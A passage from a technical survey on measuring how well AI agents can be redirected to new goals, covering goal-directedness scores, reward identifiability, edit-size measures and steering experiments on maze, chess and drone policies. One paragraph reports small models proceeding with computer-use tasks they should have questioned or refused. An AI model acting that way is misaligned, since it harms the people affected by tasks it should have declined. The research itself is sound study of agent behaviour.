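Comparing an agent's performance on its new and old goals is the most direct test of whether redirection reduced its skill, but the two goals have to be equally hard. Arghal and colleagues' work with mazes suggests how to match their difficulty. They reflected, rotated and transposed each maze, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. GPT-OSS-20B did about equally well on the original and altered mazes, with no statistically significant difference on any of their metrics. A new goal made in one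 of these ways would therefore be a fair test for an agent like this, though it would reveal little about performance on harder goals.

### What one average leaves out

Suppose two edited robots both have an average $R$ of 0.7 over ten targets. One scores 0.7 on every target, and the other scores 1 on seven and 0 on three. If the goal range includes every target with an $R$ of at least 0.6, it covers all ten targets for the first robot and seven for the second. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the first robot's range to zero and leaves the second's at seven. Reporting $R$ for each goal avoids having to choose a threshold.

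A robot redirected to the packing table can still visit the loading bay, its old goal, before reaching the table. Its score on the new goal would show this only if the detour delayed it. Evaluators can detect the detour by also scoring the redirected agent on its old goal and comparing the result with the specialist's score on that same goal, since even a specialist will sometimes pass the bay. Language-model agents can also keep working towards an old goal after they receive a new one.

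Arghal and colleagues found a similar distraction that barely showed in success rates. In some mazes they left a key but removed the door it opened, so the key was useless. GPT-OSS-20B still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Nobody had redirected this agent away from keys, so this isn't strictly a leftover goal, but counting non-optimal moves in the same way would reveal one.

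An edit may also damage abilities that the new goal doesn't need, which only a test on unrelated tasks will show. This damage can increase abruptly as the edit gets larger. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model that had to carry out several operations in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that carry a description of the next operation. When they cut 122 of these heads off from the task and the code, the model could still carry out the next operation about as well as before. When they cut off a broader set of 250, its success rate fell sharply.

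Measured competence also depends on what counts as success. Sen Sharma and colleagues also copied the heads' output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, and the model then began implementing the copied operation in up to 96 per cent of cases. They counted partial implementations as successes, so the result is strong evidence that the copying redirected the model, but it doesn't show that 96 per cent of the model's programming competence survived.

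### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A high $R(g)$ means that the agent achieves $g$, but not necessarily that it pursues $g$. An edit that made the warehouse robot circle the whole building could score close to 1, because the robot would pass the packing table on nearly every trip.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, look at the agent's individual choices instead. On their definition, an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes a utility function $U$ and considers every average score on $U$ that some policy could get. For each score, it finds the policy that is as random as possible while still getting that score. These policies are the predictions. They cover every level of skill, so an agent can count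 as goal-directed without being good at its goal. For an agent with policy $\pi$,

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi'$ ranges over the predictions, $D$ over the agent's decisions, and $n_D$ is the number of options at each decision. $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that the prediction gave to the option the agent took, given what it could observe. The second logarithm is what a blind guess would have earned.

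MacDermott and colleagues' example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability (with natural logarithms) is

$$0.8\,\log 0.8 + 0.2\,\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A blind guess scores $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable and has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice, while a mouse that flips a coin has an MEG of 0.

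A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, and one that always avoids it scores 0.69. The predictions include policies that do worse than chance, so minimising a utility function counts as much as maximising it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They also suggest a simple correction, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than a random one. Measuring retargetability requires this correction, because a mouse redirected from always seeking cheese to always avoiding it has an uncorrected MEG for cheese of 0.69 both before and after.

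MEG also depends on how hard the goal is. In CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid, the agent has to reach a corner square while wind pushes it towards a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to two, three and four, and measured the MEG of an optimal policy each time. MEG for the true goal fell as the goal got wider, because more policies would have done well and success was therefore weaker evidence that the policy was aiming for the goal. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The optimal policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well. A redirected agent can therefore have an $R$ of 1 and a low MEG for the same goal.

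The maximum MEG rises with the number of decisions and options, so raw scores from a short maze and a long one aren't comparable. The choice of variables matters even more, because any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the "goal" is to take the actions it takes. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Computing MEG also requires running other policies in the same environment. The researchers did this only in small environments and warn that it may be infeasible in large ones.

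### Inability and lack of effort

A redirected agent can score badly on $g$ because it lacks the skills or because it isn't using them. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested language models operating a computer on tasks they should have questioned or refused. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-11B, set out to do the tasks anyway in 84.4 and 88.8 per cent of cases but completed only 21.1 and 17.7 per cent. Their completion rates alone would have made them look much more cautious than they were.

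Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two causes with a score of the same form as $R(g)$:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{V_{\pi} - V_{\text{rand}}}{V_{c} - V_{\text{rand}}}$$

$V_{\pi}$ is the agent's score on a task, $V_{\text{rand}}$ is the score from choosing actions at random, and $V_c$ is the best score possible for an agent with the same relevant abilities $c$. Because the baseline is random behaviour rather than an unedited agent, GD measures how fully an agent uses its abilities to pursue a goal, not how much an edit changed the agent.

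The difficult part is estimating $V_c$. Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, that a model can measure any number of times. Every reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. In one task the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding recorded errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is $V_c$.

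With five blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 17 cm, but the towers it builds average only 16.5 cm. Its GD is the 1.5 cm it gains over random divided by the 2 cm its measuring skill would allow, or 0.75. Against an optimal policy it would score 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, but part of that shortfall comes from its limited measuring skill.

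Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, on this task and three others. In one, the model had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurements. Most models had a GD below 1, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower.

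GD did not always match raw performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a very high GD on it because they built about as well as expected from a separate test of their building skill. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when building was all they had to do, but they were no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score on the tower task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, it scored well below what its abilities allowed.

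*GDM paper*, a short online review, puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70. It concludes that the test is mostly saturated, so the test couldn't show whether later models are more goal-directed than these. It also notes that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks and whose overall score can be calculated from the subtask scores.

Combining subtasks may itself be a skill, so a low GD could reflect inability after all. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, reports that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the whole task, and suggests that one reason is their limited ability to notice and undo early mistakes. Everitt and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. They also led the Gemini models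 through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once, so the length of the text wasn't the main problem. This evidence is fairly convincing for the tower task, where a model only has to measure again, but less so for tasks with many steps that can go wrong.

GD helps to interpret a redirected agent's low $R$. If somebody redirects the warehouse robot to fetch boxes and its arm can lift only half of them, it may have an $R$ of 0.5 relative to a stronger robot and a GD of 1. If it can lift all of them but keeps driving to the loading bay, both its $R$ and its GD will be low.

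### Whether behaviour can identify a goal

All these scores are based on behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit many goals, such as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. This is a well-known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite.

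An experimenter can try to identify an agent's goal by changing its environment, for example by moving the coin. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that if an agent behaves optimally in every environment, an experimenter who can choose how actions move it between states can recover its reward function with a small number of experiments. Only the reward's scale and zero point remain unknown, and these don't change the goal. An agent that is indifferent to everything can't be identified, since it may do anything. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea, with the experimenter choosing each new environment in turn. The agents whose retargetability is in question usually don't behave optimally in every environment, so Amin and Singh's proof usually doesn't apply to them.

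Without that requirement the problem gets much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. A mouse that always finds the cheese may like cheese and plan well, or hate cheese and plan as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze, so watching the mouse in more mazes won't show which is right. Preferring the simpler description won't help either, because the two are about equally complex. Some implausible descriptions are even simpler, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the mouse's observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that one has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable planner.

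The same behaviour can come from an agent that pursues a goal well or from one that pursues the opposite goal backwards, choosing the actions that serve it worst. This ambiguity is less damaging for retargetability than for learning what people want, because someone who can write a new goal into an agent sees how its behaviour changes with what they write, which a passive observer never does. If the agent reaches every target they enter, it makes no practical difference which kind of agent it is, unless an edit changes only the planner. For example, a mouse that hates cheese and plans backwards goes to the cheese, but it would start to avoid cheese if somebody corrected its planning.

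Redirected agents can also be hard to predict because we don't know their beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that an agent's behaviour outside training may be impossible to predict even if the agent is optimal, we know its goal, and it correctly predicts what its actions do in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and then has to treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. They construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. For the new patients, treatment B is better in one model (an average benefit of 0.8, against 0.2 for A), and treatment A is better in the other (0.8, against 0.4 for B). The AI's past choices don't show which model it has learned. They also prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular choices, more easily when the new situation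 was already common in training. An $R$ measured in one set of mazes is therefore weak evidence about mazes of a different kind, even if the redirection gave the agent exactly the intended goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a maze with no cheese, where every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a wandering mouse is as "optimal" as any other. This case is easy to handle, since MEG is zero for a goal the agent can't affect, and $R(g)$ is undefined because $V_0$ equals $V_{\text{ref}}$. Their point about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse's goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not being hungry, and each further distinction needs another experiment. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025)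 also accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. Anyone who claims that an agent has been redirected to $g$ should state which alternatives to $g$ the tests excluded.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. This test excludes things like a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe, because the rock won't adapt if the pipe gets wider. A mouse on ice that learns that its feet now slide the opposite way should start stepping away from the cheese in order to reach it. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that Flint's retargetability can identify the part of a system that makes the decisions, because changing almost anything in the system will change where it ends up. The same test can be used to address this problem for a redirected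 agent, which should find a new route to $g$ if somebody blocks the old one.

Most trained networks fail the strict form of the test because their weights are fixed, so they can't adapt to a change that doesn't appear in their input. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as the agent, and generally not the trained policy. A fairer version of the test includes the change, such as the new wall, in the network's input.

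Looking inside the network can add evidence that behaviour doesn't give. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers to read GPT-OSS-20B's activations, and recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A wrong turn that makes sense on this map is a sign of poor perception, not of a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical, because different networks may represent the same goal in entirely different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers couldn't tell from the weights which task a network had learned. But comparing the raw weights of many separate networks is much harder than reading the activations of one, so this result is only weak evidence against Arghal and colleagues' method.

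Sen Sharma and colleagues' transplants go further than reading the model's activations, because they changed what it did. In the C++ program, the model carried out the copied operation with different code from the Python original, as one would expect if the heads carry a goal rather than a fixed sequence of steps. But the team also reports that models of this size don't robustly keep to a goal when they meet unexpected obstacles.

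## How small and how localized the intervention is

The size of an intervention often depends on what one counts. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, a post that formalises two measures from *The ground of optimization*, gives a clear example. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is either live or dead, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and its neighbours'. A glider is an arrangement of live cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is an arrangement that emits a stream of gliders.

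The post defines a pattern as retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, some small change makes the pattern reach that goal in all of a shared set of surroundings. It suggests three ways to measure the change: the number of cells changed, the area they cover, and the length of the shortest description of the change. Turning a glider gun sends its gliders into a different quadrant of the grid. The turn takes only two bits to describe because there are four possible directions, but it moves nearly every cell in the gun.

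Another of the post's examples is a pattern that works as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads an input from a tape and writes an output. Changing the input on the tape retargets the machine to a different output, and the post counts this as a small change on all three measures. However, the change is small only if the input is short. If the machine only copied its input, retargeting it would require writing out the entire output.

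### Numbers edited and distance moved

In a neural network, the most obvious measure of an edit's size is the number of weights or activations it changes. The single-activation edit to the maze-solving network has a size of one. But one can reduce this count by letting one number control many others. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, but fixed random matrices spread their effect over weight matrices throughout a language model with 7.6 billion weights. The edit is tiny if one counts the trained numbers, but it is hardly localized. Locality therefore needs a separate measure, such as the share of layers or weights that change.

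The norm of an edit (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) also reflects how far each number moves. Its weakness is that it depends on the network's internal scale, which is partly arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying the weights leading into a unit by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves the behaviour unchanged. After this rescaling, an edit to the outgoing weights has the same effect with a tenth of the norm.

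Two changes of nearly equal norm can also have very different effects. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (David, Caillon and Allauzen, 2026) compares two ways of compressing a LoRA adapter, a set of small add-on matrices that fine-tuning adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter had been trained on maths problems. The first method produced a slightly smaller relative error in the adapter's weights than the second (0.54 against 0.56), but it kept only 3 per cent of the improvement from fine-tuning, compared with 86 per cent for the second. The first method had removed rows that contributed little to the total error but a lot to the behaviour.

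An edit that harms a model at one size can even improve it at another. David and colleagues trained an adapter for the language model Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems paired with the wrong worked explanations. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 77.6 per cent without the adapter to 23.7 per cent with it. After they compressed the adapter heavily, accuracy rose to 82.9 per cent, and much of that recovery came just from shrinking the edit.

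### Change in action probabilities

A third approach ignores the network's internals and measures how much the agent's choices change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original policy $\pi$ and the edited policy $\tilde\pi$, averaged over observations $o$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid o)}\right]$$

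Suppose a warehouse robot turns left at a junction half the time before an edit and 80 per cent of the time after it. The divergence at that junction is $0.5\log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.2) \approx 0.22$. If the robot passes nine other junctions equally often and behaves as before at each of them, the average divergence across all ten is only 0.022, even if the one changed turn determines where the robot ends up.

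KL divergence works for any kind of edit, including a new instruction, and rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. But it measures how much the behaviour changes, not the size of the edit. Entering a new address in a car's navigation system may change nearly every turn, so the KL divergence is large even though the edit is tiny. A retargetable agent should respond to small edits in this way, so a low KL divergence isn't a merit in itself. The measure also fails for policies that always take the same action in a given situation, because it becomes infinite whenever the edited policy never takes an action that the original sometimes took.

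### Policy Gradient Steering

KL divergence is more useful as a fixed budget. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, gave different kinds of edit the same target KL divergence and then compared what each one achieved. Their own method, PGS, adds a fixed vector to a trained policy's activations. The user records a few runs and scores them with a temporary reward, such as +1 for taking the upper of two routes and −1 for the lower. The vector is

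$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t\,\bigl(G_t - b(o_t)\bigr)\,\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)\right]$$

Moving the activations $h$ along the gradient $\nabla_h \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ makes the chosen action $a_t$ more likely. $G_t$ is the total reward from that decision onwards, with later rewards discounted, and $b(o_t)$ is a baseline such as the average. An action shifts the vector towards its gradient if it led to a better result than the baseline, and away from it otherwise. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for runs recorded from a different policy and equals 1 when the runs come from the policy itself.

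At every step the user then replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$. For small edits, the KL divergence is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top F v$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ records how sensitive the action probabilities are to movement in each direction. Setting this equal to a budget $\varepsilon$ gives the strength:

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

If $v^\top F v$ is 0.8 and the budget is 0.1, then $\alpha$ is 0.5. Doubling $\alpha$ would quadruple the divergence.

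Poupart and colleagues first tried this in a small gridworld with two routes from the start to the goal. They had trained the policy only to reach the goal, and it took the upper route 43 per cent of the time. They then compared PGS with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and ReFT, which trains a small adjustment to the activations.

The second test used Maia-1500, a network that predicts the moves of human chess players of a given rating. Each of three tactics (forks, pins and skewers) had its own edit, fitted on 40 puzzles. The gains in the table are increases in the log-probability of the correct move on new puzzles, so a gain of 0.4 makes the correct move about 1.5 times as likely. The chess counts cover all three edits together.

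| Edit | Numbers stored, gridworld | Upper route taken | Numbers stored, chess | Gain, one edit at a time | Gain, all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 32 | 80% | 1,152 | 0.403 | 0.804 |
| ReFT | 66 | 77% | 9,288 | 0.378 | 0.761 |
| LoRA | 76 | 75% | 46,080 | 0.378 | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning | 484 | 83% | 663,552 | 0.382 | 0.807 |

With the same budget of 0.1 per edit, PGS did about as well as fine-tuning while storing a small fraction as many numbers. (LoRA exceeded the budget in the gridworld, averaging 0.138.) But the ranking of the methods changed on a Maia network that imitates weaker players, where PGS had the smallest gain from single edits.

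In the gridworld, Poupart and colleagues changed the agent's preference between routes but not its goal, and it still ended up on the same square. The experiment shows how to measure the size of an edit but provides no evidence that anyone could redirect this agent to a different square. The chess edits don't clearly give the network three new goals either. Adding the other two edits doubled the gain, which would not have happened if each edit affected only its own tactic. By the approximation above, three edits with unrelated effects would have a combined KL divergence of 0.3, and three identical ones 0.9. The measured figure for PGS was 0.69, which suggests that the three vectors overlap heavily, perhaps in a general preference for tactical moves.

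The chess experiments also show how much the location of an edit matters. PGS vectors in only the first of the network's six main blocks had an average gain of 0.417, slightly more than vectors in all six, although they used a sixth of the numbers. Vectors of the same size in the last block had an average gain of only 0.152. Storing a separate value for every square of the board raised the count of numbers to 73,728 and halved the gain. Finding the smallest edit that works therefore requires trying several places, and a failure in one place is weak evidence about the agent.

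If one method fails to retarget an agent, another may still work. A common way to build a steering vector is to subtract the average activations in one kind of run from those in another. In the gridworld, this left the route preference almost unchanged. At the fork, runs that will go up and runs that will go down have identical activations, because the agent has seen the same thing in both. The activations differ only after the agent has chosen a route. PGS avoids this problem because it uses the gradients of the two actions, which differ even at the fork.

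A KL budget limits how much an intervention changes behaviour, but KL divergence doesn't measure whether the change is in the intended direction. For example, Poupart and colleagues tried to increase passing in a simulated football team that completed about 6 passes per match. PGS raised the average to about 30, though with a wide spread between matches. A random vector with the same norm and almost the same KL divergence (0.11 against 0.12) left the average at 5.6.

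### Edits chosen by a learned controller

A PGS vector stays the same throughout a run, so its size is easy to state. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used edits that change at every step. They took a trained policy that flies small drones to their destinations without collisions, kept its weights fixed, and trained a second network, the controller, to adjust the policy's activations. At each step the controller rescales and shifts a few features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, most of them zero.

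In simulations with eight drones, the intervention reduced the average error in keeping a square formation from 0.280 to 0.086. The share of runs without collisions fell slightly, from 99.5 to 98.5 per cent. In another task, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras, which were absent from the original training. The number of times a camera could see a drone fell from about 3,597 per run to 1,151.

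Each adjustment is small, but the original policy has no input that describes cameras. Only the controller receives the distances to the camera zones, so the ability to fly around them must come largely from the controller. The size of this intervention must therefore include the controller's weights, the autoencoder and the training that produced them. The individual adjustments don't need to be counted separately, because the controller computes them. The whole system is a second trained agent, although it is small enough to run 100 times a second on a miniature drone's microcontroller.

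Das and colleagues' comparisons help to show what each network contributed. A constant edit along one feature made the formation worse, with an error of 0.466, and no drone reached its goal safely, so the adjustments evidently had to respond to the situation. When the learned network acted on the motor commands instead of the activations, with the same inputs and amount of training, the formation error fell only to 0.247. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of steps crashed in every run. The original policy supplied most of the flying skill, and the learned network controlled how that skill was used.

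### Bits to name a goal and bits to spell out a plan

An edit that only specifies one of $N$ equally likely goals can be very short, since this takes $\log_2 N$ bits. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses a similar count for environments, where identifying which of $K$ known arcade games an agent will face takes at most $\log K$ bits. The argument that follows is a construction, not a published measure, and extends this count to edits and plans.

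Suppose the warehouse robot can go to any of 100 floor squares. Specifying a square takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If the route passes 30 junctions with three exits each, specifying the route takes $30 \times \log_2 3 \approx 48$ bits, and a route twice as long takes 95. If seven bits are enough to redirect the robot however far away the square is, the robot must be working out the route or have it stored. If longer routes need larger edits, the edit is probably supplying the plan as well as the goal.

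A complete policy is even longer. Listing which of four moves is right for each of the 100 squares takes 200 bits, so an edit of that size could replace the robot's whole policy. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) reaches the same quantity in a different way, by showing that an optimal policy contains $n \log m$ bits of information about a world with $n$ states and $m$ actions.

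A large edit may still contain only a goal, expressed inefficiently. Two 64-bit coordinates take 128 bits, even if there are only 100 squares to choose from. Some goals also need many bits however they are expressed. Telling the robot to put 40 boxes in a particular order takes about 159 bits, because there are about 2^159 possible orders, and none of those bits describe how to move the boxes. If the edit grows with the length of the plan, that is therefore better evidence that it contains a plan than its size alone. A small edit proves little unless the goal is held out, because it may only select a memorised route.

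One can also count bits in the resulting behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) treats the goal as a random variable and measures how many bits an observer learns about it by watching the agent. The maximum is the goal's entropy, which is $\log_2 N$ for $N$ equally likely goals. If someone redirects the warehouse robot to random squares and an observer of its trips learns only 3 of the 6.6 bits on average, the trips don't reliably distinguish many of the squares from one another.

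Even the PGS vector takes up far more bits than are needed to specify a goal. Its 32 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, take up 1,024 bits. Choosing between two routes takes one bit, and specifying the four or five moves of a route takes about nine. Most of the stored bits are probably unnecessary, so a fair estimate of the edit's size requires compressing it first.

### Compressed edits and intrinsic dimension

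David and colleagues measure edits by compressing a trained adapter to various sizes, loading each version back into the model, and calculating how much of the adapter's reduction in error on new examples survives. The calculation has the same form as $R(g)$, with the model without the adapter as the unaltered agent and the model with the full adapter as the reference. The behavioural rate is the smallest tested size that keeps at least 90 per cent of that reduction. It is an upper limit on the number of bits needed, because a better compression method might need fewer.

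The result depends on the model as well as the task. For the same maths data, the rate was 0.41 bits per adapter value on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on a closely related model specialised in mathematics. How much information an edit must carry depends on what the model already contains. A retargetability score should therefore describe an agent together with a way of editing it.

An older approach limits the size of the edit before training begins. In 2018 Chunyuan Li and colleagues drew random directions in the space of a network's weights and trained only how far to move along each one. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of directions with which training reaches a set share of normal performance, usually 90 per cent. In 2020 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues applied this measure to language models and found that fine-tuning often needs surprisingly few directions.

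Morris and colleagues went much further with reinforcement learning. They trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, and brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91 per cent on GSM8K. The paper gives two scores for the untrained model, 76 per cent in the text and 88.2 in a table of baselines from earlier work. The higher score would make the gain less than four points. Results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six maths tests, the average rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 with 196. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2, so training 196 numbers achieved 87 per cent of the full gain.

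The adapters that David and colleagues compressed were far larger. On Qwen2.5-7B, an adapter of that kind has about 40 million values, which take up about two megabytes at 0.41 bits each. This figure isn't directly comparable with Morris and colleagues', because David and colleagues measured how well the model predicted worked solutions, while Morris and colleagues measured only whether its answers were right. But the gap fits Morris and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which is that a model trained by imitation has to learn the wording of each solution as well as the method, whereas a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about success. When they trained 13 numbers by imitation instead, accuracy on GSM8K reached only 83 per cent.

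*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning makes a low-dimensional change to a language model. It tests this by training a small adapter to reproduce the fully trained model's action probabilities, with KL divergence as the error measure.

Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 per cent of their best performance. If the same were true of new goals, larger models would be easier to redirect. But these experiments only made models better at mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models may already have had the knowledge and learned little more than a style, such as writing longer answers.

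Counting bits also leaves out the work of finding the edit, which can take a long time even if the edit is quick to apply. To find their 26 bytes, Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, and went through the set three times. That makes 90,000 graded attempts for a single run, and they repeated the training at several learning rates. PGS needed one gradient step and 40 puzzles per tactic, and five puzzles produced most of the same effect. The number of examples and training steps therefore belongs with the number of bits, especially when the question is how easily someone who doesn't already have the edit could redirect the agent.

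## Measurements on two game-playing networks

Mini and colleagues edited a single activation in a maze-solving network in one of the first experiments to measure retargetability under that name. They tried to send the network to every square of a maze and recorded how well each attempt worked. In a later study of an agent that plays the survival game Craftax, researchers tried more varied goals and had to change far more of the network.

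### A maze network with two goals

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network by reinforcement learning. The network has 3.5 million weights and steers a mouse through mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or staying put. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner.

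When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. They examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point called the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances in the maze. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the decision square or to the top-right corner. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese also had a small effect, even though walls can block that path.

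The network therefore had two goals before anyone edited it, and the maze's layout affected which one it pursued. The unedited network's score is high for target squares on the way to the top-right corner, where the mouse tends to go anyway, and low for squares far from that route.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds to a place in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found eleven with high values where the cheese was.

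To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved to its place in the other maze, and should have no effect if the cheese is in the same place in both. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

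A related test in 30 mazes gave a weaker result. It measured the average change in action probabilities over all the open squares. The change was 1.26 per cent when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze, and 0.88 per cent when it was in the same place. About 70 per cent of the effect therefore remained, which suggests that the channels also carry other information. This average gives little weight to a large change at one important square, so the 40 and 11 per cent are probably the better guide to where the mouse will go, though they don't show that the eleven channels only track cheese.

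### From one activation to a heatmap

For the smallest edit, Mini and colleagues picked a target square and set the matching activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at every step. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. They chose 5.5 after trying several values on a single maze. In some other mazes, the edit didn't change the mouse's most likely path.

They then scored the edit on many targets with a measure they call the normalized path probability. Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one direct route from the start to each square. If the route takes $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, the score is

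$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

For example, if the correct moves on a three-step route have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is the cube root, 0.6. Taking the root makes near and distant squares comparable, because a mouse that is equally reliable at every step gets the same score at any distance.

To make a heatmap, they removed the cheese, then for each open square edited the network to target that square, calculated the square's score, and coloured it to match. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that they hadn't found.

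The figure of 0.647 is an average probability per step, not a 65 per cent success rate for the whole route. The mouse has to get every step right to follow the direct route, and the table shows its chance of doing so if every step has the same probability.

| Probability of the correct move | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.647 | 11% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.695 | 16% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
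| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

At ten steps, the small difference between 0.647 and 0.695 doubles the chance of going straight to the target.

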